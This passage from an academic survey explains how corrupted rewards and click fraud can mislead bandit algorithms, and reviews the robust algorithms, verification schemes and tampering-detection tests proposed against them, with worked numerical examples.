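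A post-choice attacker also benefits from the division by $p$. Suppose the reward is reading time in minutes, with a maximum of 1, and Exp3 currently shows article A with probability 0.01. A reader who is shown A stays for 0.6 minutes, but the attacker reports 0.1. Exp3 then records an estimate of $0.1/0.01 = 10$ instead of $0.6/0.01 = 60$, so changing the reward by 0.5 shifts A's estimate by 50.

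Under pre-choice corruption, the attacker doesn't know in which of the next hundred rounds the algorithm will choose A. To be sure of corrupting that round, they must lower A's reward by 0.5 in all of them, which uses 50 units of budget for the same expected shift. A post-choice attacker can wait until the algorithm chooses A and corrupt only that round. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) explains that large estimates do little harm when the feedback is uncorrupted, because they are rare in proportion to their size.

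With two articles and Exp3 tuned for a million rounds, a single false report initially leaves A's weight only about 2% lower than it should be. But the error persists because the weights depend on the sum of all past estimates. If A's true average is 0.1 minutes higher than B's, honest feedback moves the totals back towards A by 0.1 per round on average, so making up for the false report takes about 500 rounds.

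In the version of Exp3 with losses, an attacker who adds $c$ to the loss of an article lowers its probability by at most $\eta c$, however rarely the site shows it. Ma and Zhou use this bound to find the smallest total change to the losses that an attack needs. In their example, one arm has a loss of 0 and the target has a loss of 0.5. The attacker has to push the better arm's probability from ½ towards zero, so the total change must be at least about $1/(2\eta)$, which is about 600 with the standard learning rate for a million rounds.

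A lower $\eta$ raises the attack cost but also increases Exp3's regret. Any attack that works against every algorithm with regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ must have a cost of at least order $T^{\alpha}$ against some of them. The attack matches this lower bound in the easy scenario, but in the general scenario a gap remains between the bound and the attack's cost of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$.

### A bonus that cancels the damage

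Di and Gu (2026) propose a defence against this amplification in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, an October preprint. Each of their $K$ arms has $d$ known features. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, and an adversary can change the weights in every round. After the learner chooses, the adversary can also change the observed rewards, by at most $C$ in total. Unrelated articles are a special case in which $d$ is about $K$.

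Their algorithm builds on another way of describing Exp3. Let $S_i$ be the total estimated reward of arm $i$. In each round, the learner picks the probabilities that maximise $\sum_i p_i S_i - \psi(p)$. The function $\psi$ is called a *regulariser* and keeps the learner from putting everything on one arm too early. If $\psi(p) = \tfrac{1}{\eta}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, the solution is exponential weights. Di and Gu replace it with

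$$\psi_t(p) = \sum_i r_{t,i}\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\, p_i \log p_i - \alpha p_i\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant the learner sets, unrelated to the regret rate above, and $r_{t,i}$ is the *radius* of arm $i$, which never decreases. The algorithm builds its estimates so that changing the observed reward by $c$ shifts the estimate for arm $i$ by at most $3|c|\,r_{t,i}$, whichever arm the algorithm chose. Over the whole run, tampering can therefore shift the arm's total by at most $3C$ times the arm's final radius.

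The learner subtracts $\psi_t$, so the term $-\alpha p_i$ has the same effect as adding a bonus of $\alpha r_{t,i}$ to the arm's total. Di and Gu set $\alpha = 3C + L/\eta$, where $L$ is of order $\log(KT)$. The $3C$ term cancels the most that tampering could have taken from the best arm, and $L/\eta$ covers random error. Liu and Lai's defence against swapped actions also credits each arm with the largest error an attack could cause.

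For unrelated articles, the radius is at least $1/p$. Changing a reward by 0.5 when its article has a probability of 0.01 still shifts the estimate by 50, so the defence comes entirely from the bonus. If $C$ is 10 and the attacker uses all of it while A has a probability of 0.01, A's total falls by up to 1,000. A's radius is at least 100, so its bonus is at least 3,000.

The bonus makes the learner try rarely chosen arms more often, which costs reward. To limit this, the algorithm chooses the radii and the probabilities together. With high probability, its regret on the true rewards is of order

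$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate without tampering, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $dC$. The best previous result for this problem had $\sqrt{d^3T}$ as its first term.

These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. For two articles, a million visits and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem allows a loss of about 690,000 clicks even with $C = 0$, and about 190 more for each unit of $C$. Always showing B instead of A would lose only 50,000 clicks. In this example, the guarantee becomes informative only after more than 300 million visits. Di and Gu state that they audited the proofs, and that two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the algorithm and the main proof strategy and carried out the derivations.

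### When the budget is large

The learner must know $C$, or an upper bound on it, in advance. If $C$ is at most of order $\sqrt{T/d}$, tampering does not change the order of the regret. Beyond that, the regret grows in proportion to $C$. With ten unrelated articles and a million visits, a budget of 100,000 makes $dC$ as large as the number of visits, so the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome.

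An attacker can also exceed the budget the learner is prepared for. A learner prepared for a budget of $C = T^{0.7}$ has a regret guarantee of order $T^{0.7}$, up to logarithmic factors, even when nobody tampers with the rewards. The attack in the easy scenario therefore still works against it, with a total change to the rewards of the same order. That total is more than the learner prepared for, but its share of $T$ still shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

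Low regret also does not protect one seller from another. Ma and Zhou give the example of two equally popular products. A fair recommender would show both, but a seller who gets it to show only their own causes no regret. The allowance for tampering makes this possible even when the seller's product is slightly worse. With $d = 10$, $C = 1{,}000$ and a million visits, $dC$ is 10,000 clicks. Even ignoring the constants, the site could show an article with a 9% click rate instead of one with a 10% click rate on every visit and stay within its guarantee.

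## Click fraud and algorithms that tolerate corrupted rewards

A platform that sells pay-per-click advertising earns money only when visitors click, so it learns which advertisements attract clicks and shows those. A company can exploit this with a bot that searches for terms that trigger a rival's advertisement but never clicks on it. The rival's recorded click rate falls, and the platform shows the company's own advertisement instead. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) use this kind of click fraud to motivate a model in which most rewards vary around fixed averages but a manipulator alters some of them. They wanted algorithms that do nearly as well as UCB when nobody tampers and lose performance gradually as tampering increases.

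In their model, the manipulator corrupts rewards before the platform chooses an advertisement, knowing the genuine rewards and the probability of each choice. The budget $C$ therefore adds up the largest change made to any advertisement's reward in each round, whether or not the platform shows that advertisement.

This way of counting suits a bot because its operator spends resources on every search, whichever advertisement appears, and can decide in advance how the bot will respond to each advertisement (for example, "ignore A, click on B"). Each search changes a reward by at most 1, so $C$ is at most the number of bot searches.

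### How 74 searches can remove the best advertisement

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB. The platform shows the advertisements in turn and surrounds each average with a confidence interval. When one interval lies entirely below another, the platform permanently drops the advertisement with the lower one. For clicks, an interval that extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{2n}}$$

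on either side of the average after $n$ showings is wide enough to contain the true click rate throughout, with probability at least $1-\delta$. (Lykouris and colleagues leave out the 2 in the denominator, which makes their intervals about 40% wider.)

Suppose visitors click on advertisement A 15% of the time and on B 5% of the time, a gap of 0.1. The platform expects a million visits and accepts a 5% chance of error. Without bots, and if the observed click rates are close to the true ones, it drops B after showing each advertisement about 3,640 times. By then it has lost about 364 clicks by showing B instead of A.

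Now suppose bots make the first 74 searches, clicking on B and ignoring A. After 37 showings each, A has an average of 0 and B an average of 1. Each interval extends just under 0.5 from its average, so the two no longer overlap and the platform drops A. Users then see only B, so no genuine click can bring A back. Over a million visits, the platform loses nearly 100,000 clicks.

The company behind B would have to pay for its 37 clicks. A bot that only ignores A avoids this expense but takes much longer at these click rates. If A's average stays at zero and B's at its genuine 5%, the intervals separate only after about 14,600 showings of each.

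False results do the most damage when they come early. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead consider a manipulator who corrupts each round independently with probability $\eta$. This has the same effect as shifting each advertisement's average by at most $\eta$. If bots make 1% of all searches, they can move each click rate by about one percentage point, and A stays well ahead of B. But many advertisements have click rates that are much closer together. If the genuine rates were 1% for A and 0.8% for B, the same bots could click only on B and raise its recorded rate to about 1.8%, and the platform would prefer B for as long as the fraud continued.

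### Wider intervals for a known budget

If the platform knows an upper limit on $C$, it can allow for the worst case. Changes that add up to $C$ can move an average over $n$ showings by at most $C/n$, so Lykouris and colleagues extend the interval by $C/n$ on each side. With $C = 100$, the platform cannot drop any advertisement until each has had more than 200 showings. Before then, the allowances for two advertisements add up to at least 1, the largest possible difference between their click rates. At $n = 10{,}000$, the allowance is 0.01.

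| | Ordinary intervals | Intervals widened by 100/n |
|---|---|---|
| Bot searches needed to remove A, if bots make all the early searches | 74 | 612 |
| Showings of each advertisement before the platform drops B, without fraud | 3,640 | 7,070 |
| Clicks lost by then | 364 | 707 |

Elimination therefore takes almost twice as long, and the platform loses another 343 clicks even if no bot appears. If a bot uses its whole budget of 100 to make A look worse and B better, the platform still keeps A, but only after showing each advertisement about 8,590 times.

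These figures assume that the genuine averages are close to the true rates. The proofs also allow for bad luck, so their limits are higher. Lykouris and colleagues show that, with their wider intervals, the platform drops an inferior advertisement after at most

$$\frac{36\log(2KT/\delta) + 6C}{\Delta^2}$$

showings. In the example the limit is about 65,500 without an allowance and 125,500 with one. Their regret bound is of order $\sum_a (\log(KT/\delta) + C)/\Delta(a)$, where the sum covers the inferior advertisements. Wang and colleagues later found that the $C$ term in the number of showings has to be divided only by $\Delta$, which lowers the limit to about 71,500. Since each showing of B costs $\Delta$ clicks, the part of the regret that comes from $C$ no longer depends on the gap.

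### Parallel layers for an unknown budget

A platform rarely knows how much fraud gets past its filters. Gupta and colleagues describe a simple solution for the case in which all the corruption comes at the start. The platform discards its records and restarts the elimination at visits 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first restart after the fraud ends uses only genuine clicks. The regret is of order $C + \sum_a 1/\Delta(a)$, up to logarithmic factors. However, the manipulator may continue after the launch, which this solution does not cover.

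Lykouris and colleagues use random sampling to cover later fraud too. In their simplest version, the platform still knows $C$, but the allowance no longer adds to its losses when there is no fraud. The platform runs two elimination procedures with separate records and picks one at random for each visit. With $C = 100$, the fast procedure gets 99% of visits and uses ordinary intervals, while the slow procedure gets the remaining 1%. On average, only one of 100 false results reaches the slow procedure, and with 95% probability no more than six do. The slow procedure therefore needs an allowance of order $\log T$ instead of $C$. When it drops an advertisement, the fast procedure must drop it too. If the fast procedure then has none left, the platform shows one that the slow procedure has kept.

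A bot may still trick the fast procedure into dropping A. The platform then shows B on at least 99% of visits until the slow procedure has collected enough data to drop B. With the intervals in the paper, this takes about 9,300 showings of each advertisement within the slow procedure, or 1.9 million visits in total. In a run of a million visits, the platform would not recover. The guarantee has the same weakness. Without fraud the regret is of order $\sum_a \log(KT/\delta)/\Delta(a)$, like that of UCB, but with fraud it is of order

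$$KC \sum_a \frac{\log^2(KT/\delta)}{\Delta(a)}.$$

For an unknown $C$, the platform runs about $\log_2 T$ such procedures, or *layers*, which makes 20 for a million visits. Layer $\ell$ receives a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the visits, and layer 1 also gets whatever is left over. If $C$ is 100, layer 7 gets one visit in 128 and on average less than one unit of corruption. Any advertisement that a slower layer drops disappears from all the faster ones. The regret is at most of order

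$$\sum_a \frac{KC\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta).$$

The platform doesn't need to know $C$, and without fraud its loss is only a factor of $\log T$ larger than UCB's. In a refinement of this result, the loss from each inferior advertisement depends only on the corruption of its own rewards and those of the best advertisement.

Some loss of order $C$ is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues describe two advertisements, one that everyone clicks on and one that nobody does. If a manipulator makes them look identical for the first $C$ visits, the platform can only guess between them, and it loses about $C/2$ genuine clicks. Their upper bound on the loss, however, multiplies $C$ by $K/\Delta$ and logarithmic factors.

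### BARBAR: no advertisement is dropped for good

Gupta and colleagues remove most of these factors with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs of increasing length and never eliminates anything:

1. At the start of an epoch, the platform has an estimated gap $\hat\Delta_a$ for each advertisement. It plans $\lambda/\hat\Delta_a^2$ showings of that advertisement, where $\lambda$ is a constant.
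2. It chooses at random on every visit, with probabilities in proportion to the planned numbers.
3. At the end of epoch $m$, it estimates all the gaps again from that epoch's clicks alone. No estimate may fall below $2^{-m}$.

Suppose false results have raised A's estimated gap to 0.5, while B's is 0.1. The platform then plans $4\lambda$ showings of A and $100\lambda$ of B. A still appears on about 4% of visits, and genuine clicks from those visits can correct its estimate in the next epoch. Because the order within an epoch is random, a manipulator who must act before the platform chooses an advertisement cannot target the few visits that show A. False results from earlier epochs affect only how often each advertisement appears, and this effect fades with every epoch.

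With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

$$KC + \sum_a \frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}\log\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\right).$$

The budget is now added to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. The factor $K$ remains because BARBAR discards the data from earlier epochs. Gupta and colleagues construct a case with one good advertisement and $K-1$ worthless ones, in which the manipulator suppresses every click on the good one for a whole epoch. All $K$ advertisements then look equally good, so in the next epoch the platform shows each one about $C$ times and loses about $(K-1)C$ clicks. Gupta and colleagues also describe a version of elimination that avoids this factor when $C$ is known.

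The proof uses a large constant, $\lambda = 1024\ln(8K\log_2 T/\delta)$, which is about 9,000 in the example with A and B. The first three epochs take about 377,000 visits, and the estimated gaps stay at their minimum throughout, so the platform shows A and B equally often. The fourth epoch would need another 1.15 million visits, also divided equally. After a million visits without any fraud, BARBAR would have lost about 50,000 clicks, as many as a platform that chose at random. A smaller $\lambda$ would reduce this loss, but the proof would not cover it.

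### Tsallis-INF: slower forgetting than Exp3

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, start instead from algorithms built for hostile rewards. Like the version of Exp3 that uses losses, theirs keeps a total estimated loss $L_a$ for each advertisement and divides each observed loss by the probability of the choice. It then sets the probabilities to

$$p_a = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2 (L_a - x)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t},$$

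where the platform picks $x$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under Exp3, the probability of an apparently inferior advertisement falls exponentially as its estimated loss grows. Here it falls only with the square.

After $t$ visits without tampering, B is about $\Delta t$ clicks behind A, and the formula gives B a probability of about $1/(\Delta^2 t)$. With $\Delta = 0.1$, this is 0.1% at visit 100,000 and 0.01% at visit one million. Over $T$ visits, B appears about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times, the same order as under UCB.

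The slower decline also protects an advertisement whose click record has been falsified. If tampering has put A's estimated click total 1,000 below B's at visit 10,000, A still appears on about 0.8% of visits. Exponential weights with the same learning rate would show A on about two visits in a billion.

For any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, Zimmert and Seldin prove an expected regret of at most $4\sqrt{KT} + 1$. If the rewards have fixed averages, a single best arm and corruption of at most $C$, the expected regret is also at most

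$$\sum_a \frac{4\log T + 12}{\Delta(a)} + 2C$$

plus smaller terms. In the example with $C = 100$ this comes to about 950 clicks, counting rewards as the platform receives them. On genuine clicks the limit is up to $2C$ higher, or about 1,150. The corresponding limit for Exp3 is about 1,870. Tsallis-INF needs to know neither $C$ nor the number of visits, and its constants are small enough for the guarantee to be useful here. But its guarantee concerns the average over many runs, whereas the bounds for layers and BARBAR hold with high probability in a single run. Lykouris and colleagues prefer the latter for applications such as advertising, since an average can hide occasional large losses.

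In simulations without tampering, with average losses close to ½, Tsallis-INF did much better than UCB1 and Exp3 and only slightly worse than Thompson sampling. Zimmert and Seldin also constructed problems in which the average losses change over time but the gaps between them stay the same. On these problems, the regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to $T$, while that of Tsallis-INF stayed logarithmic.

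For large $C$, Zimmert and Seldin's bound grows only as $\sqrt{C}$. This is consistent with the unavoidable loss of order $C$ because their bound counts the corrupted rewards, while that loss is measured in genuine rewards. Gupta and colleagues explain that an algorithm such as Exp3 can make up for lost genuine clicks with gains in the corrupted rounds. They argue that false clicks should not count in cases such as click fraud, and a platform that has to refund advertisers for those clicks would presumably not want to count them either.

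In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, Zhao and Tan (2026) extend the $\sqrt{C}$ result to advertisements that share features. They also show that the bound must depend on the smallest gap $\Delta_{\min}$. On some problems, once $C$ and $T$ are large enough, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ or $\sqrt{C/\Delta_{\min}}$, whichever is smaller.

### When the manipulator sees the advertisement first

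Malware on a genuine visitor's computer can wait until A appears and then block the click. An employee who edits the click reports can do the same. In these post-choice attacks, only changes to the click results of the advertisements shown count toward the attacker's budget.

Random sampling no longer protects the platform, because the attacker can wait until A is shown and use the budget only then, as against Exp3. Suppose the two-layer algorithm runs with $C = 100$ and an attacker has already made the fast procedure drop A. A then appears only when the slow procedure shows it, on about one visit in 200, so all of the remaining budget reaches the procedure that was supposed to be safe. The attacker can just as easily recognise the occasional showings that BARBAR gives to apparently bad advertisements. Wang and colleagues note that Tsallis-INF and similar algorithms don't work against post-choice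 attacks either.

Widened intervals still work, because they don't depend on chance. Whenever the attacker acts, changes that add up to $C$ can't move an average by more than $C/n$. Wang and colleagues prove that elimination with a known $C$ has regret of order

$$\sum_a \frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)} + KC$$

under either kind of tampering. Against post-choice attacks, no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $KC$. In their proof, one advertisement earns a small reward $\epsilon$ per showing and the others earn nothing. The attacker reports 0 whenever the good one appears and can afford to do this $C/\epsilon$ times. To find it, the platform has to show many of the others that often too.

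With ten advertisements, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 100$, the attacker can hide the good one for 1,000 showings, and the construction then guarantees that the platform loses at least 400. An attacker who had to act before the platform chose an advertisement would use 0.1 of the budget on every visit, whichever advertisement appeared. The budget would run out after 1,000 visits, during which the platform could lose at most 100.

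If the platform sets its allowance for a budget of 100 and the attacker spends more, the guarantee no longer applies. When $C$ is unknown, Wang and colleagues therefore run the elimination in phases, each twice as long as the last. The platform first assumes a large budget and later halves it from one phase to the next. Each phase uses only its own data.

With two advertisements, a million visits and a true budget of 100, the assumed budget drops below the true one when a phase is about 8,000 visits long. The platform may then drop the best advertisement. But 100 false results have little effect on that many visits, and in one phase they can only make it prefer an advertisement at most about five percentage points worse. The loss per visit is of order $KC$ divided by the length of the phase, and the remaining visits can be about $C$ times as many as that phase contained. Multiplying the two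 gives a loss of order $KC^2$, and the total regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT} + KC^2,$$

up to logarithmic factors. A budget of order $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 in a million visits, is thus enough to make the regret grow in proportion to $T$. Under pre-choice corruption, the $KC$ term in BARBAR's bound would be only about 2,000 for the same budget and two advertisements, before constants.

Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs about 20 copies of the elimination procedure, each set for a different budget, and learns which copy to follow. Its expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$, which grows more slowly than $T$ even when $C$ is of order $\sqrt{T}$. The phased algorithm has lower regret for budgets below about $T^{4/9}$ (460 for a million visits).

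### Why low regret limits protection

The choice between those two algorithms reflects the general limit described earlier. If an algorithm's regret without tampering is $R$, an adversary who tampers with rewards after each choice can ruin it with a budget of order $R$. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove this limit for linear models in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*.

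The reasoning is the same as in the first attack by Jun and colleagues. With two advertisements, an attacker who lowers the better one's average by $2\Delta$ makes it look worse than the other by $\Delta$. The platform then shows the better advertisement at most $R/\Delta$ times, so the attacker's changes add up to at most $2R$.

With more advertisements, the attacker needs an even smaller budget. If $d$ inferior advertisements together account for regret $R$, at least one accounts for no more than $R/d$, and the attacker can hide that one. The theorem by He and colleagues accordingly gives a sufficient budget of order $R/d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

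Wang and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between low regret and resistance to attack with an exponent $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. If regret over $T$ visits is of order $T^\alpha$ without tampering, and an unknown attack budget $C$ adds regret of order $C^\beta$, then $\beta$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = ½$, the platform loses about 1,000 clicks over a million visits without tampering, ignoring constants, and an attack budget of about 1,000 can raise the loss to the order of the number of visits. With $\alpha = ¾$, both the loss without tampering and the budget needed for such an attack rise to about 32,000.

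### Choosing for individual visitors

Elimination requires a fixed set of advertisements that the platform can drop one by one. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that this approach fails when the available choices change from visit to visit, as they do when each choice combines an advertisement with the features of a new visitor. The paper's method gives records different weights, but its regret is of order $dC^2\sqrt{T}$ when $C$ is unknown, according to the comparison by He and colleagues. A budget of $C = 10$ would multiply the regret by 100.

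He and colleagues reduce this by choosing the weights differently. Their platform predicts rewards by ridge regression with one set of coefficients on $d$ features, as in the shared-parameter models described earlier, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Let $u_t$ be the uncertainty about the choice in round $t$ before the platform scales it into a bonus, which is large when the platform has seen few similar cases. In ordinary regression, one false reward can shift the estimate a great deal when $u_t$ is large but has little effect in a familiar case.

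Optimistic algorithms deliberately choose options with large $u_t$, which gives an attacker many opportunities. He and colleagues therefore give the record of round $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{s}{u_t}\right\}.$$

A change of size $c_t$ can then add at most $|c_t|\,w_t u_t \le s\,|c_t|$ to the error, and all the changes together can add at most $sC$. Setting $s$ to about $\sqrt{d}/C$ keeps this total below $\sqrt{d}$, the order of the random error that the algorithm has to allow for anyway. With ten features and $C = 100$, $s$ is about 0.032, so a record with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.06. As similar visitors arrive, $u_t$ falls and the weights rise to 1. Roughly the first 2,000 similar records together count as much as 1,000 records at full weight.

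The regret is of order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the attacker sees each choice. Both terms match known lower bounds. For an unknown budget, He and colleagues suggest setting the weights as if $C$ were $\sqrt{T}$. This keeps the regret at order $d\sqrt{T}$ for any budget up to $\sqrt{T}$, but gives no useful guarantee for larger budgets. If the attacker must act before the choice is made, combining their method with a procedure by Wei and co-authors (2022) gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ without knowing $C$. Seeing the choice first thus gives the attacker the same kind of advantage as in the problem without visitor features.

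These guarantees assume that genuine rewards rarely lie far from their average. This holds for clicks, but the amount a customer spends can occasionally be enormous, and such a reward may distort the estimate as much as a false one. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, handle both problems. They replace the squared error in the regression with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. This limits how far any single reward, genuine or false, can shift the estimate. They also divide each error by a scale that increases with $C$ and the uncertainty $u_t$. For small errors, this has nearly the same effect as the weights used by He and colleagues.

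An earlier method by Yu and co-authors (2025) also covered corruption and extreme rewards, but it required the noise to have a finite variance and solved a new optimisation problem over all past records on every visit. Tani and Futami update the estimate from the newest record alone, so the computation per visit doesn't grow with the size of the log. They require only a finite average of $|\text{noise}|^{1+\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. For a known budget of at least 1, the regret is of order

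$$d\,T^{\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}} + d\,T^{\frac{1-\epsilon}{2(1+\epsilon)}}\,C,$$

up to logarithmic factors. With finite variance, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the result is the same as that of He and colleagues. With $\epsilon = ½$ and a million visits, the first term is ten times as large, and each unit of corruption also costs ten times as much.

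## Verifying rewards and detecting tampering

Algorithms that tolerate corruption rely only on reported rewards, so enough tampering defeats all of them. Some operators can check part of these rewards. A shop can compare a reported sale with its bank records, and a news site can pay for a secure channel that delivers some clicks unaltered. Rangi and colleagues call this *verification* and let the site pay to learn the true reward on any visit. In their model, the attacker acts after the site chooses and can change every unchecked reward to any value between 0 and 1.

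### Checking first, then committing

The simplest scheme is Secure-ETC, where ETC stands for "explore, then commit". The site tries out the articles and verifies every result until the chance that it has picked the wrong favourite is at most $1/T$. It then shows the favourite on all remaining visits and ignores any further reports, so altering them has no effect. A wrong choice loses at most $T$ clicks and happens with probability at most $1/T$, so it adds at most one click to the expected loss. Exploration has to continue until the site reaches this confidence, because a length fixed in advance could leave too high a risk of error when two articles have similar click rates.

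Rangi and colleagues leave the choice of exploration procedure open. The elimination procedure from the click-fraud example works for two articles. With an error probability of $1/T$, its confidence intervals separate after about

$$n = \frac{2\log(2KT^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

showings of each article, if the observed averages are close to the true ones. For click rates of 10% and 5% and a million visits, $n$ is about 23,200. The site makes 46,400 checks and loses about 1,160 clicks, however much the attacker alters. With ten million visits, it needs only 53,800 checks.

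Any algorithm needs at least order $\log T$ checks to keep its expected loss at order $\log T$. In the proof, the attacker reports 0 for every unchecked reward, so the algorithm can learn only from the checks. After $n$ checks, the chance of favouring the wrong article is still at least about $e^{-kn}$, where $k$ depends on how different the articles' rewards are. The site risks this error on each of $T$ visits, so the chance must fall to about $\log T/T$ to keep the expected loss at order $\log T$, which requires order $\log T$ checks.

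### Secure-UCB and its constants

Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the last visit. Rangi and colleagues therefore also designed Secure-UCB, which favours the better article while it is still checking. It shows the article with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{400\log T}{n_a}},$$

where the average and the count $n_a$ include only verified rewards. It checks the result if

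$$n_a \le \frac{1200\log T}{\hat\Delta^2}$$

and otherwise discards it. Here $\hat\Delta$ is a cautious estimate of the gap between the best two articles: the lower confidence limit of the leader minus the highest upper limit among its rivals, or zero if that is negative. At first $\hat\Delta$ is zero and the site checks everything. Once it discards a result, none of the numbers in either formula changes, so it shows the same article for the rest of the run. In effect, Secure-UCB commits too.

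It also makes on the order of $\log T$ checks, but the constants are much larger. The table shows how many checks each scheme makes in a million visits with two articles, again assuming that averages are close to their true values.

| Gap | Secure-ETC with elimination | Secure-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 460 | 106,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,900 | 664,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,600 | all 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 46,400 | all 1,000,000 |

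For any gap below about 0.13, the limit on $n_a$ exceeds a million, so Secure-UCB never stops checking. With a gap of 0.05, its large bonus also makes it show the worse article on about 290,000 visits. The limit that Rangi and colleagues prove is higher, exceeding a million checks even for a gap of 0.5. Secure-UCB shows that UCB can be combined with verification, but on a site of this size Secure-ETC needs far fewer checks.

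### A fixed number of checks

Rangi and colleagues prove that if an auditor can make only $B$ checks and the attacker's budget is unlimited, the regret can be of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$. In their construction, one article has an average reward slightly above ½ and the others have exactly ½. The attacker replaces all unchecked rewards with coin flips. With ten articles, 1,000 checks and an advantage of 0.025 for the best article, the proof gives a loss of at least 15,800 in a million visits. With 10,000 checks, the construction uses a smaller advantage, and the loss is still at least 5,000.

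This is consistent with the result for Secure-ETC. For a given gap, on the order of $\log T$ checks are enough, but the number needed grows with $1/\Delta^2$. With a fixed number of checks, some gaps are too small to detect, and the site may show the wrong article throughout. If each check counts as much as one lost click, the number of checks plus the regret is at least of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case.

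Secure-BARBAR limits the damage from pre-choice corruption with a fixed number of checks, which it divides equally among the articles and uses on each article's first showings. It then continues like BARBAR, which re-estimates every article in each epoch, but keeps the new averages close to the verified ones. After 2,000 checks of an article, its recorded average can differ from its verified average by at most three percentage points (at 95% confidence) plus a sixteenth of its last estimated gap. No amount of click fraud can therefore make an article with a verified click rate of 10% appear to have a rate of 50%.

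Up to logarithmic factors, corruption then adds regret of order

$$K\min\left\{C,\ T\sqrt{K/B}\right\},$$

whereas for BARBAR it was $KC$. With two articles and 4,000 checks, the second term is about 22,000, so the checks improve the guarantee only against larger budgets than that. The proof's constants are so large that this part of the bound exceeds the number of visits in any run of a million. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar method for post-choice attacks that requires the site to know $C$. They leave open whether one exists for an unknown $C$, and also what a site could achieve with checks that reveal only whether someone has altered a reward.

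### Late, noisy and corrupt checks

All of these results assume that a check is immediate and always correct. Delay is the least serious problem. A shop might not know whether a sale was final until the return period ends. If it alternates between two products while it waits, it loses, on average, half the gap between their sale rates per visit. With a gap of 0.05 and a delay of 100,000 visits, it loses about 2,500 sales.

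Random errors in the checks increase the number needed. If a check mistakes a click for no click, or the reverse, 10% of the time, the apparent gap shrinks to 80% of the true one. Secure-ETC then needs about 56% more checks, or 72,500 instead of 46,400 in the example.

A check that favours one article is more dangerous because repeating it does not remove the error. In Amazon's market for fake reviews, recruited reviewers buy the product, so confirming the purchase would not expose the false rating. An attacker who can bribe the auditor needs to erase only about 1,200 verified clicks on A to make it look no better than B. If A fell far enough behind, Secure-ETC would then commit to B and never check the evidence again.

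### Rewards that change over time

An operator without trustworthy checks can still look for inconsistencies in the reports. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a *test of homogeneity*, which checks whether all of an article's rewards could have come from the same distribution. After each showing, the site computes an interval $\hat\mu \pm \beta(n)$ around the article's average, where $\beta(n)$ is the same noise allowance as in Jun and colleagues' attack. It raises an alarm if the article's intervals so far no longer share a common point. If the rewards are genuine, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ all the intervals contain the true average, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most $\delta$.

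In the reading-time example, articles A and B average 0.6 and 0.5 minutes, with noise of 0.1. Suppose the site shows B first and then A. With so little data on B, the attack by Jun and colleagues lowers A's first recorded time to about −0.22 minutes, which keeps A off the page for a long time. The interval after this first reading ends at 0.09. By the time A returns, the attacker has a better estimate of B and can leave A's next two readings of 0.6 unchanged. A's average then rises to 0.33, with an interval that starts at 0.11. Because of the large early change, this interval doesn't overlap the first one, so the alarm goes off at A's third showing.

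Wang and colleagues show that the test can also catch the online attack by Liu and Shroff, because the amount it subtracts varies over time. By the same formula, the test would catch the batch of 1,038 false dislikes added to a popular article. It would also catch the three-phase attack by Xu and colleagues once the target had been displayed about 130 times, since the target's rewards go from all zeros to all ones and then back to normal. The attacker would have stopped by then, but the operator could discard the records and start again.

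An attacker who makes the same kind of change from the first showing onwards leaves no such trace. For example, an attacker who knows the true averages can pass the test by subtracting 0.2 minutes from every reading of A. An attacker can also pass by reporting zero every time, or noise with a constant average. Genuine changes can trigger a false alarm, because the test assumes that averages stay fixed even though readers lose interest in old news.

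### An attack designed to pass the test

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that avoids detection even though the attacker doesn't know the averages in advance. They assume that the first reward of the run reaches the site unaltered and comes from an article other than the target. The first time each remaining non-target article is shown, the attacker chooses an amount large enough to put its reward far below the first article's, then subtracts the same amount every time that article is shown. The altered rewards vary just as the genuine ones do, so they are no more likely to set off the alarm.

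The article shown first needs different treatment because its first reward, $r_1$, is already in the record. After $n$ showings, the attacker sets its average to

$$r_1 - \beta(1) - \beta(n),$$

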